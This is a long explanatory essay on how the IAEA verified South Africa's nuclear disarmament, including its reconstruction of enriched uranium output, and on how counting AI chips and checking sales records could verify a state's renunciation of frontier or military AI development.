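# Verifying that a state has given up a dangerous capability: South Africa's nuclear weapons and advanced AI

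## What South Africa gave up, and what a state renouncing AI would have to show

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It completed six bombs between 1979 and 1989 and partly built a seventh, took everything apart in secret in 1990 and 1991, and told the world in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then spent about five months checking the story. With no bombs left to examine, they used uranium stocks, plant records, emptied buildings, broken components and interviews, and concluded that the evidence fitted the government's account.

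The same problem would arise if a government announced that it had stopped developing the most powerful AI systems, or that its armed forces had ended their AI work. Rival governments would want to know whether the announcement was true, especially if they meant to slow down in return. South Africa is one example of how such a claim can be checked, but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on his service as the weapons engineer on the IAEA team to warn against assuming that success there guarantees success in the next country.

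### The weapons programme, 1969 to 1989

The programme started with mining. In 1969 South Africa's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee to study whether nuclear explosives had peaceful uses, and in March 1971 the minister of mining approved secret research on them. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the main report on the inspections, dates the turn to weapons to 1974, when the prime minister approved a limited nuclear deterrent. Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, puts the official change at about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that officials of Armscor, the state arms company, place it in October 1978. The sources disagree about what ministers intended, which inspectors cannot measure and which made no difference to the uranium the plant produced.

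Producing that uranium was the hard part. Less than one percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share to at least 20 percent in highly enriched uranium (HEU), and South Africa's weapons used uranium enriched to 80 percent or more. The country developed its own enrichment process and built a pilot plant, called the Y-Plant, beside its nuclear research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Operators drew off the first HEU in January 1978, and by the second half of 1979 they had enough for one bomb.

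South Africa chose the simplest kind of bomb, a gun-type device. A propellant charge fires one piece of HEU down a barrel into another, forming a mass large enough to explode. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, describes the finished weapon as about 1.8 metres long and one tonne, with an estimated 55 kilograms of HEU and a calculated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons.

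Workers dug two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, but a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977 and the government abandoned it under diplomatic pressure. The Atomic Energy Board assembled the first device in November 1979, for an underground demonstration if one became necessary. Armscor then took over production and completed a second device in 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. The government had decided in 1985 to stop at seven. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, about 200 million dollars at the 1995 exchange rate.

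Accounts differ slightly even on the number of bombs. Kelley counts seven nuclear explosive devices. The IAEA counts six complete devices, plus an HEU core and other parts for a seventh. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, also said that six of a planned seven were completed.

### How the programme ended

F.W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down and the weapons had become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. The main steps after that are listed below.

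| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| 1 February 1990 | The Y-Plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders in writing that Armscor dismantle every device, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| July 1990 | Dismantling begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons |
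| 6 September 1991 | The last HEU from the weapons reaches the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs a safeguards agreement, which puts its nuclear material under the IAEA's routine system of accounting and inspection |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa hands the IAEA its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and facilities |
| November 1991 | IAEA inspections start |
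| 17 to 23 March 1993 | On de Klerk's order, officials destroy the programme's documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons and offers inspectors full access |
| 25 March to 13 August 1993 | An IAEA team visits the former weapons sites |
| 9 September 1993 | The IAEA reports that its findings fit the programme South Africa declared |
| 2011 | The IAEA publishes its "broader conclusion" on South Africa for the first time, covering 2010 |

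Stumpf takes 26 February 1990 as the official end of the programme. He also says that South Africa had fully dismantled the deterrent before it joined the NPT, which slightly simplifies the timeline. By his own account, the dismantling was "essentially complete" in late June 1991, and the last HEU travelled back during the night of 5 to 6 September, eight weeks after accession. The delay did not affect the accounting, because the list South Africa owed the IAEA described its holdings as of 30 September.

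That list was a declaration, a state's own written account of what it had, what it did and what is left. It included the HEU from the bombs but did not mention the bombs. South Africa was within its rights to leave them out, because the NPT binds a member from the day it joins, and the initial report covers only material and facilities that exist when the safeguards agreement takes effect. A programme that had already ended fell outside it. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that inspectors suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived, because of the large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal at Pelindaba. Confidentiality rules kept them from saying so in public.

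De Klerk's speech disclosed the weapons programme behind the inventory that South Africa had been legally required to declare. The inspections that followed were transparency visits, which a state accepts voluntarily and beyond its legal duties. The IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team and visited the workshops, vaults and test site. In September 1993 it reported that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had been returned and that it had no indication that sensitive components survived. Stumpf calls the outcome a positive verdict by the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states. The IAEA (1993) resolution was more reserved. It took note of the report and asked South Africa to continue its policy of full transparency.

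The IAEA took much longer to reach its fullest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country has remained in peaceful activities, including any the country might have failed to declare. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa first received this conclusion in the IAEA's statement for 2010. In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* (2011), Minty, speaking as South Africa's representative on the IAEA board, said the country had waited nearly 18 years.

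### Why an ending is harder to check than a limit

South Africa made a renunciation, which is a state's claim that it has ended a capability altogether rather than limited it. Verification is how others check whether such a claim is true. Most arms control sets limits, and small errors matter less when verifying a limit. Suppose a treaty allows a state 1,000 warheads and inspectors miss ten. The state has one percent more than it should, and the military balance hardly changes. If the state has promised to have none, the same ten warheads are a secret nuclear arsenal. With South Africa's bomb design, an error of 55 kilograms of HEU would have been enough for one bomb.

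A limited programme also keeps operating, with its factories running and its staff at work, so inspectors can compare its figures from month to month. Once a programme has ended, inspectors find empty rooms, which look much the same whether the work stopped or moved elsewhere.

Whoever checks a renunciation has to establish that what the state declared is gone or turned to permitted uses, that the state left nothing out, and that the capability is not coming back. The IAEA team's objectives in 1993 covered all three. Its members had to confirm that the weapons uranium was back under safeguards and the weapon components destroyed, assess whether South Africa's account of the programme was complete and correct, and work out how to maintain assurance that the capability "would not be regenerated".

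Under that mandate, all of the inspectors' work is meant to establish whether a declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. South Africa's initial report gave amounts of uranium and of U-235, and inspectors checked those figures by measuring the material and analyzing samples in laboratories. This is laborious but straightforward, since inspectors know from the declaration where to look and what to expect.

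To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for what it leaves out, with no list to follow. The team that reported in 1992, six months before de Klerk's speech, faced this problem at Vastrap, a site South Africa had not listed. The IAEA had heard about it from elsewhere and asked to go. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors saw a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide on a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. That finding was accurate, because South Africa never tested a device there. But the building matches the shed that Armscor, by Stumpf's and other accounts, had put up in the late 1980s over one of the two test shafts, so the inspectors had very likely stood on top of a shaft without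 knowing it.

According to the 1992 report, the team had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. The value of that finding depends on how good the search was. The IAEA had learned this in Iraq the year before, when inspectors discovered a large weapons programme in a country whose declared sites they had been visiting for years. De Klerk told parliament that events in Iraq were the main reason certain countries had questioned the IAEA's verification, and that some countries also accused South Africa of not fully disclosing its enriched uranium.

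### What South Africa kept

South Africa renounced nuclear weapons but not nuclear technology. It destroyed the weapon components and most of the design documents, decontaminated the Armscor workshops, and filled the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. Kelley writes that the country kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium metal under IAEA safeguards and used it to produce medical isotopes. It also kept running a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power stations, and it continued research on laser enrichment. De Klerk told parliament that the enrichment technology and the material were an important asset.

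De Klerk went further after the speech, saying "This country will never be able to build a nuclear device again," according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. Taken literally, this cannot have been right. South Africa still had the uranium, the engineers and experience of a simple design, so it could have built another bomb. De Klerk had given up the finished weapons and the organisation that made them. For the rest, he offered a promise and inspectors who would notice if the uranium moved. The useful measure here is reconstitution time, meaning how long a state would need to rebuild what it gave up. The IAEA applied a version of this measure to the debris. For a component to count as destroyed, it had to meet several tests, one of which was that nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could build a new one.

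### What an AI capability consists of

Asking the same questions about AI requires knowing what a state could give up. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data, rather than from rules its developers wrote for tasks such as translating a sentence or finding a flaw in software. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, feed in text, images or other data, and have a computer adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. This computation is called a training run. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them and suitable computers can run the model.

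Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute. It is counted in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. AI chips, processors specialised for this work, do the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a developer ran 100,000 of them for 90 days at a third of their top speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. That many chips need data centres, large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. The same chips and buildings are also used to run finished models for customers and for scientific computing.

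The remaining ingredient is algorithms, the methods for designing a model, preparing its data and training it efficiently. They exist as code, published papers and researchers' know-how. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so the number of chips needed tends to fall over time.

These ingredients differ greatly in how well anyone could show that a state had given them up. Chips are a little like uranium, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal or remove. Weights are a computer file. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and destroying one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Algorithms are like the bomb designs that South African officials shredded, because the people who wrote them can remember them after the documents are destroyed. A chip keeps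 no lasting trace of a forbidden training run, whereas an enrichment plant leaves waste that inspectors can measure decades later.

### Two different promises

"Giving up AI" could mean many things, and two promises are worth keeping apart.

A state could promise to end frontier AI development, meaning work on general-purpose models at least as capable as the best that exist. The promise would cover large training runs and the research that leads up to them. In the countries that lead the field, private companies do most of this work, so the government would have to answer for firms as well as its own laboratories, and say whether those firms could rent computers abroad. It would also have to say what happens to existing models, because a promise to stop development, read narrowly, would let the state keep using all the models it has, much as South Africa kept its uranium.

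The word "frontier" is also hard to pin down, because the frontier moves. If the promise refers to the best models in existence at any given time, a state may build today's best model in a few years, once others have surpassed it. A fixed limit on training compute avoids that problem, but better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models within the limit. Under either definition, ordinary AI work continues, so an inspector would have to check the renunciation within an active, legal industry that uses the same chips, buildings and people as the forbidden work would.

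A state could instead promise to end its military AI programme, meaning work to build or adapt AI for weapons, targeting, intelligence or command. This covers many separate projects, from software that recognises vehicles in drone footage to systems that sort intercepted messages or suggest targets. Many need only a small fraction of the compute of a frontier model, and they take place inside institutions that already work in secret. Whether a project breaks the promise depends on its purpose, so the same model on the same chips could be allowed for planning delivery routes but banned for planning air strikes.

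Ending frontier AI development would not end military AI, or the reverse. A state could stop all frontier development and still fit small image-recognition models to its drones. It could also close every military AI project but let its companies train the strongest models in the world, and its army could adopt one later. The promise to end military AI is therefore closer to what South Africa did, which was to give up the weapon and keep the industry behind it. Ending frontier development is more like stopping all enrichment above a certain level, including for civilian purposes, and proving it for every plant in the country, which South Africa never offered to do.

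The three tests apply to both promises. For frontier development, inspectors would have to find that the declared large training runs had stopped, that no undeclared data centre was continuing them, and that the state was not keeping chips, staff and code ready for a restart. For military AI, they would have to find that the declared projects had closed, that no classified unit had continued them under another name, and that the armed forces were not adapting civilian models. A covert programme, meaning forbidden work that continues after the state has said it ended, could be hidden in far more places under the military promise.

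No government is known to have made either promise as of December 2026. Governments have so far agreed only to limits on particular uses. In November 2024, for instance, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment covers no other military use of AI. A state that did renounce AI would also find no counterpart to the IAEA to verify it. South Africa faced the same problem with its missile programme, which it offered up alongside the nuclear one. Because no international inspectorate for missiles existed, Kelley writes, American personnel went in and destroyed much of the capability themselves under a bilateral arrangement.

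## How inspectors worked out how much enriched uranium South Africa had made

In October 1991, South Africa declared the HEU it held. To judge whether the declaration was complete, inspectors needed to know how much HEU the country had ever produced, and no outside government could tell them. According to documents that the National Security Archive at George Washington University obtained and posted, American intelligence agencies had failed to penetrate the programme's secrecy. The Institute for Science and International Security says that outsiders did not know when the Y-Plant started producing HEU or how much it made.

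The IAEA team therefore had to reconstruct the plant's entire output and compare it with the uranium in the vault. Kelley (2020) recalls in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that about a dozen people went on each of the three main visits of 1993. Most of them worked on the uranium accounts rather than on the weapons.

### Balancing the U-235

An enrichment plant does not create U-235. It splits the uranium fed into it into two streams, one with a higher share of U-235 and one with a lower share, called depleted uranium or tails. All the U-235 in the feed has to end up in the enriched product, in the tails, or in losses such as uranium stuck in pipes and filters. That gives two equations, one for all the uranium and one for the U-235 alone:

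F = H + L + T + W

f × F = h × H + l × L + t × T + w × W

F is the mass of uranium fed in, H the HEU, L the low-enriched uranium, T the tails and W the losses. Each lowercase letter is the fraction of U-235 in the material with the matching capital letter. If inspectors know the other quantities, they can calculate how much HEU the plant should have produced, then weigh the HEU the state presents. If there is less than the calculation predicts, either HEU is missing or one of the other measurements is wrong.

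Most of the difficulty comes from the tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent U-235, and the Y-Plant's tails contained 0.456 percent on average, so more than 60 percent of the U-235 that entered the plant came out in the waste. A small error in measuring a very large pile of waste can therefore exceed the quantity inspectors care about.

If a plant has left 1,000 tonnes of depleted uranium and its operators record the U-235 content as 0.30 percent when it is really 0.31 percent, the records understate the U-235 in the waste by 0.01 percent of 1,000 tonnes, or 100 kilograms. That amount then seems to be missing from the product, and the state appears to have hidden enough for about two bombs. If the operators instead record 0.31 percent when the true figure is 0.30 percent, the records overstate the U-235 in the waste by 100 kilograms. The state could then have hidden that much U-235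 in HEU and the balance would still close.

### Fifteen years of logs

South Africa first offered the operating records of the Y-Plant. The IAEA team considered these insufficient, so South Africa added the plant's accounting books, its electricity consumption since 1980, a history of uranium flows including imports, and the yearly losses its own accountants had calculated. It also handed over the records of the semi-commercial plant, its larger plant for power-station fuel.

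The inspectors were lucky that these papers existed. A safeguards agreement obliges a state to keep its records for only five years, and many of these went back to the mid-1970s. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the American national laboratory PNNL, one inspector remembers recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The team also checked whether the papers were genuine. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed some samples out, and forensic agencies from several countries, including the FBI, all found that the dates were right. The inspector who did the calculations had never doubted the logs, because the people who filled them in had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake.

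The team had too many records to read in full, so it checked a random selection for consistency and closely examined those from periods when production had risen or fallen. It compared the registers of feed and product with records of which parts of the plant had been running and how much electricity they had used.

Those operating records helped inspectors check for production that the uranium balance could miss. If a state ran undeclared uranium through its plant and hid both the HEU and the tails, its books could still balance. But the extra enrichment would have taken machine time and power. So the team also calculated how much HEU the Y-Plant could have made, given how it had actually run, and the IAEA reported in 1993 that the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

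The plant's design capacity would have been a poor substitute for this calculation. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Y-Plant was designed to deliver 10,000 to 15,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year, and later improvements raised its potential to 20,000, but chemical reactions and unwanted mixing of the gas kept it below its design output. At 10,000 units a year, it could have made about 60 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. Assuming 20,000 units would have added about one more bomb's worth to the estimate each year. Production of highly enriched uranium (HEU) also stopped for long periods. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and South Africa did not withdraw HEU again until July 1981.

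Imports were harder to check. South Africa refused to identify its foreign suppliers and withheld the shipping documents, so the team had only South African records of how much uranium the country had imported. Imported low-enriched uranium mattered most, because a plant that starts with it needs much less work to reach weapon grade. The inspectors analysed samples for signs that South Africa had fed imported low-enriched uranium into its enrichment plants and found none.

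### How much HEU the plant made

South Africa kept the totals confidential and the IAEA left them out of its reports, so the public figures are outside estimates. In 1994 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the Y-Plant had produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent over its lifetime. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, Albright (2015) estimates that the weapons programme received 478 kilograms. Of this, 385 kilograms went into the seven bomb cores, or 55 each, which matches the institute's earlier estimate. Another 88 kilograms became scrap, which South Africa recycled, and about 6 were lost.

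The plant also made HEU for the SAFARI research reactor and for mixing into power-station fuel, and much of it came out in awkward forms. The table gives Albright's breakdown.

| HEU from the Y-Plant | HEU (kg) | U-235 in it (kg) | Average enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped as gas compound for further processing | 515 | 437 | 85% |
| Held in process filters, for recovery | 144 | 60 | 42% |
| Held in powder, for recovery | 93 | 39 | 42% |
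| Mixed into imported low-enriched uranium | 92 | 83 | 90% |
| Mixed into domestic low-enriched uranium | 77 | 28 | 36% |
| Other scrap, residues and revised estimates | 72 | 30 | 42% |
| Total | 993 | 677 | 68% |

Nearly a quarter of the HEU was in filters and powders. If inspectors had counted only the clean product, they would have missed enough U-235 for about two bombs, though the uranium would have needed further enrichment before it could be used in them.

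### A gap the size of two bombs

In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the U-235 balance of both enrichment plants. It thought poor measurement might be a cause. The managers had measured their HEU carefully but saw little financial value in depleted uranium and had never set up a formal programme to measure it. They had also been unwilling to stop production and drain the equipment for a proper stocktaking. The team found South Africa's own yearly loss figures too uncertain to use.

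The report did not give the size of the gap. Cochran (1994), a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked it out in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* from the few numbers that had become public. According to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the tails averaged 0.456 percent U-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Other sources gave the mass of the tails as 370,643 kilograms. The tails therefore held about 1,690 kilograms of U-235, with an uncertainty of 526 kilograms at two standard deviations, the usual 95 percent range. A South African bomb core contained about 50 kilograms of U-235, so the uncertainty in measuring the waste equaled the U-235 in about ten bombs, more than the country had ever built.

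The corporation had said that the 526 kilograms was over five times the "actual discrepancy", which puts the discrepancy below 105 kilograms. Cochran reasoned that the officials would have said "over six times" if they could, so he put it above 88 kilograms, enough for about two bombs. The discrepancy would disappear if the average U-235 content of the tails had been 0.03 percentage points higher than South Africa thought.

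South Africa said the missing U-235 was in the tails. Stumpf explained that the corporation's staff had neither mixed the contents of the waste cylinders nor analysed them accurately enough for safeguards. This is plausible, but Cochran pointed out that a better measurement could just as easily have widened the gap as closed it. He wanted the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to measure the tails again, and wrote that at the time only South Africa knew whether it had hidden HEU.

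In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement opposing the apartheid government, charged that the government might have hidden weapon-grade material from the inspectors. In January 1993, a day before President George Bush left office, his administration reported "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with its treaty obligations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

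### What de Klerk's admission changed

De Klerk's speech in March 1993 confirmed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons, as the inspectors had suspected from the size of its HEU stock. In the PNNL conversations, the leader of the inspection team says the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because one research reactor could not explain the need for so much HEU. The speech also gave the team access to Armscor's records. The team could now trace the weapons uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to Armscor and back, and check the dismantling records for the HEU parts against the corporation's accounts. This audit led the IAEA to conclude that all the HEU supplied for weapons had been returned.

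The admission did not close the gap at the Y-Plant. After the 1992 report, members of the IAEA team made four more visits, re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture. According to the IAEA, these clarifications produced a "substantial reduction" in the gap. In September 1993 it found it "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 in the Y-Plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed, but it did not publish the size of the remaining difference. The Belfer Center instead attributes the better result of 1993 to the counting of weapons HEU that South Africa had previously left unreported. The IAEA's explanation fits the dates better, because the weapons uranium was already in the 1991 declaration.

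That wording is rightly cautious, because a remaining error the size of one bomb would have been hard to see in records this old. Still, the way the gap shrank counts in South Africa's favour, because gaps caused by careless bookkeeping tend to shrink as inspectors read more of the logs. A theft would have left a shortfall that further reading could not explain, unless someone had forged years of consistent entries on paper of the right age. Cochran's estimate rests on figures that Stumpf gave in July 1993, so it may not reflect all of the reduction that the IAEA reported that September.

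Cochran also calculated that South Africa had enough HEU for 12 bombs, though its officials said they had barely enough for six. He guessed that the surplus was too weakly enriched for their design. Albright's later figures support this, since much of the HEU was enriched to only about 42 percent on average. Stumpf complained that the outside pressure during the investigation had been unnecessary and could have derailed the process in other circumstances.

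### What stayed open

The gap at the semi-commercial plant was still unexplained in September 1993. The IAEA had given it lower priority, which made sense because the plant's layout kept enrichment below five percent, far too low for a bomb. The team also could not trace the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because the people running the programme had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no records.

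To complete the balance, inspectors also had to estimate the uranium in thousands of drums of contaminated filters and scrap stored on a hill at Pelindaba. Choosing drums at random was difficult because some stood in the last row and the hill was full of cobras. Albright reports that the measurements took years and raised the declared HEU stock by a relatively small amount. By then, the declared production of the Y-Plant had already risen from about 921 kilograms of HEU in 1991 to about 993 by the middle of the decade, as staff recovered or remeasured material after the plant closed. The IAEA had expected such corrections. The corrections also suggest that the first declaration was an honest estimate rather than a precise count, but an estimate that can change by 70 kilograms is a weak basis for ruling out one hidden bomb.

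Nobody can now repeat the inspectors' work in full. The IAEA kept the detailed records of the 1993 visits to itself, and Kelley writes that by 2004 the agency could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year. The accounts are still useful because South Africa still had a stockpile of HEU in August 2024, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

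Even with these gaps, the uranium balance was the strongest part of the verification. South Africa could not have built a bomb without tens of kilograms of HEU, which is very hard to make, and all its HEU came from one plant. That plant had left behind 370 tonnes of waste and 15 years of logs, which inspectors could check against each other. The method would have failed if there had been a secret second source of HEU. The IAEA team looked at the most obvious candidate, a programme to develop centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The team saw the hall where South Africa had planned to install a line of 48 machines but never did. In AI, only the chips can be counted in a similar way.

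## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and only a few factories can make them. They are harder to account for than South Africa's uranium, because a country may keep them in hundreds of buildings, most of them used for lawful work, and because the chips leave no waste to measure.

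The most detailed plans for counting chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes AI far smarter than humans would probably kill everyone and wants governments to halt work towards it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the possible methods, and MIRI's *Summary* restated them for general readers in 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A worldwide halt goes further than one state's renunciation, but inspectors would count chips the same way in either case.

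### A narrow supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

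Inspectors at these few points could record new chips as they leave the production line, before anyone can divert them. They could tell an AI chip from a phone processor by its large memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Under the draft treaty, any plant without such monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

Most countries import their AI chips, so foreign sellers hold sales records that the buyer cannot alter. The IAEA had no comparable source in South Africa, which enriched its own uranium and held all the production records. The main exception to this reliance on imported chips is China, where Huawei designs AI chips and Chinese factories make many of them. A government that controlled both the chip plants and the data centres could falsify the records of both.

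### From a declared list to a balance

Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents". This unit measures a chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100, so inspectors can add up chips of different models. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors had access. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Each government would then give an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and of how they are connected.

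Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction, and nobody could destroy chips unsupervised. South Africa took its bombs apart without such supervision.

To check the register, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the declared data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The sample can be small. If one percent of the chips at a large site are missing, the chance that all 300 chips in a random sample are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so inspectors would find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. Cameras and controls at the exits would then show whether chips left between visits. Checking for chips is easier than measuring the U-235 in South Africa's waste, because a listed chip is either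 there or not.

Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted it could have another computer answer from the expected place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. One alternative is to enclose the chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a device would take one to two years, and producing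 it and fitting it to existing chips another year.

Inspections at declared sites show only whether the register is correct. To test whether it is complete, inspectors have to compare it with sales records:

chips acquired = chips at declared sites + chips sold on + chips destroyed + chips missing

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that left a traceable record. This is plausible for chips a government bought openly, but less so for chips it smuggled.

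### How many missing chips would matter

In South Africa, the amount that mattered was one bomb's worth of HEU. The equivalent number of chips depends on how long the state is willing to wait:

C = N × s × u × t

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each in operations per second, the utilisation (the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice) and the time in seconds. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips that each have a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. They perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10^25.

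A chip's speed depends on how many digits it keeps in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An agreement therefore has to say which kind of operation it counts. The draft treaty would use the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

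A run of 3 × 10^25 operations is about an eighth the size of the largest runs of 2025, and the leading runs of 2026 are probably larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its capacity in a year. A tenth of that capacity, used for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, 17 times as many as the hidden site.

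Ten thousand hidden chips would not be enough to keep a state at the frontier, but they would let it train a strong model with about ten times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues rank near the state of the art in August 2025.

The formula also gives the number of chips a state would have to hide for a given run. Matching the largest runs of 2025 within 90 days takes about 84,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation. A run of 10^24 operations, the size above which the draft treaty would ban training, takes only about 320.

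Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. At the same utilisation, that would mean leaving the state with less than one percent of the chips it needs. With 840 chips instead of 84,000, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years. Inspectors could therefore overlook a few hundred chips without much harm, as long as the forbidden run is a frontier run and nobody finds a way to train the same model with less compute.

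### What is known about existing stocks

Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use. The best public substitute is a set of estimates that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has also estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running. The two figures differ because Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation.

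These figures are good enough for studying the industry but much too rough for verification. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90 percent ranges is about twice the lower end. The estimates cover only the five largest designers of AI chips and do not subtract chips that owners have retired. A count that missed one percent of 20 million chips would miss 200,000, enough for two training runs as large as the largest in 2025. A state could also plausibly claim that many missing chips were among the 4 million in transit or awaiting installation.

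A government with legal powers could count chips far better than Epoch AI, because it could demand invoices and serial numbers from everyone in the supply chain. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors could check most of it by dealing with five American companies. The remaining 29 percent is still almost 6 million chips.

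For many countries, sales records might quickly rule out a hidden frontier training run at home. A state that has never owned anything near 84,000 chips could not carry one out, even if it hid every chip it had. It could still rent chips abroad, so its promise would have to cover those too.

AI chips are harder to count when buyers have a reason to hide their purchases, as in China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. With 100,000, a developer could match the largest training runs of 2025 in 90 days, and 1 million would be enough for ten such runs at once.

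Several investigators have found parts of this trade in public records, using much the same methods that inspectors would need. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At 2025 prices, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. The mismatch suggests smuggling but doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently and not every server contains AI chips.

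*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips. The routes it describes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

A country can also use chips located abroad, which inspectors would miss if they counted only the chips on its soil. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. One of his examples is Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese firms. American authorities are investigating it over suspected smuggling.

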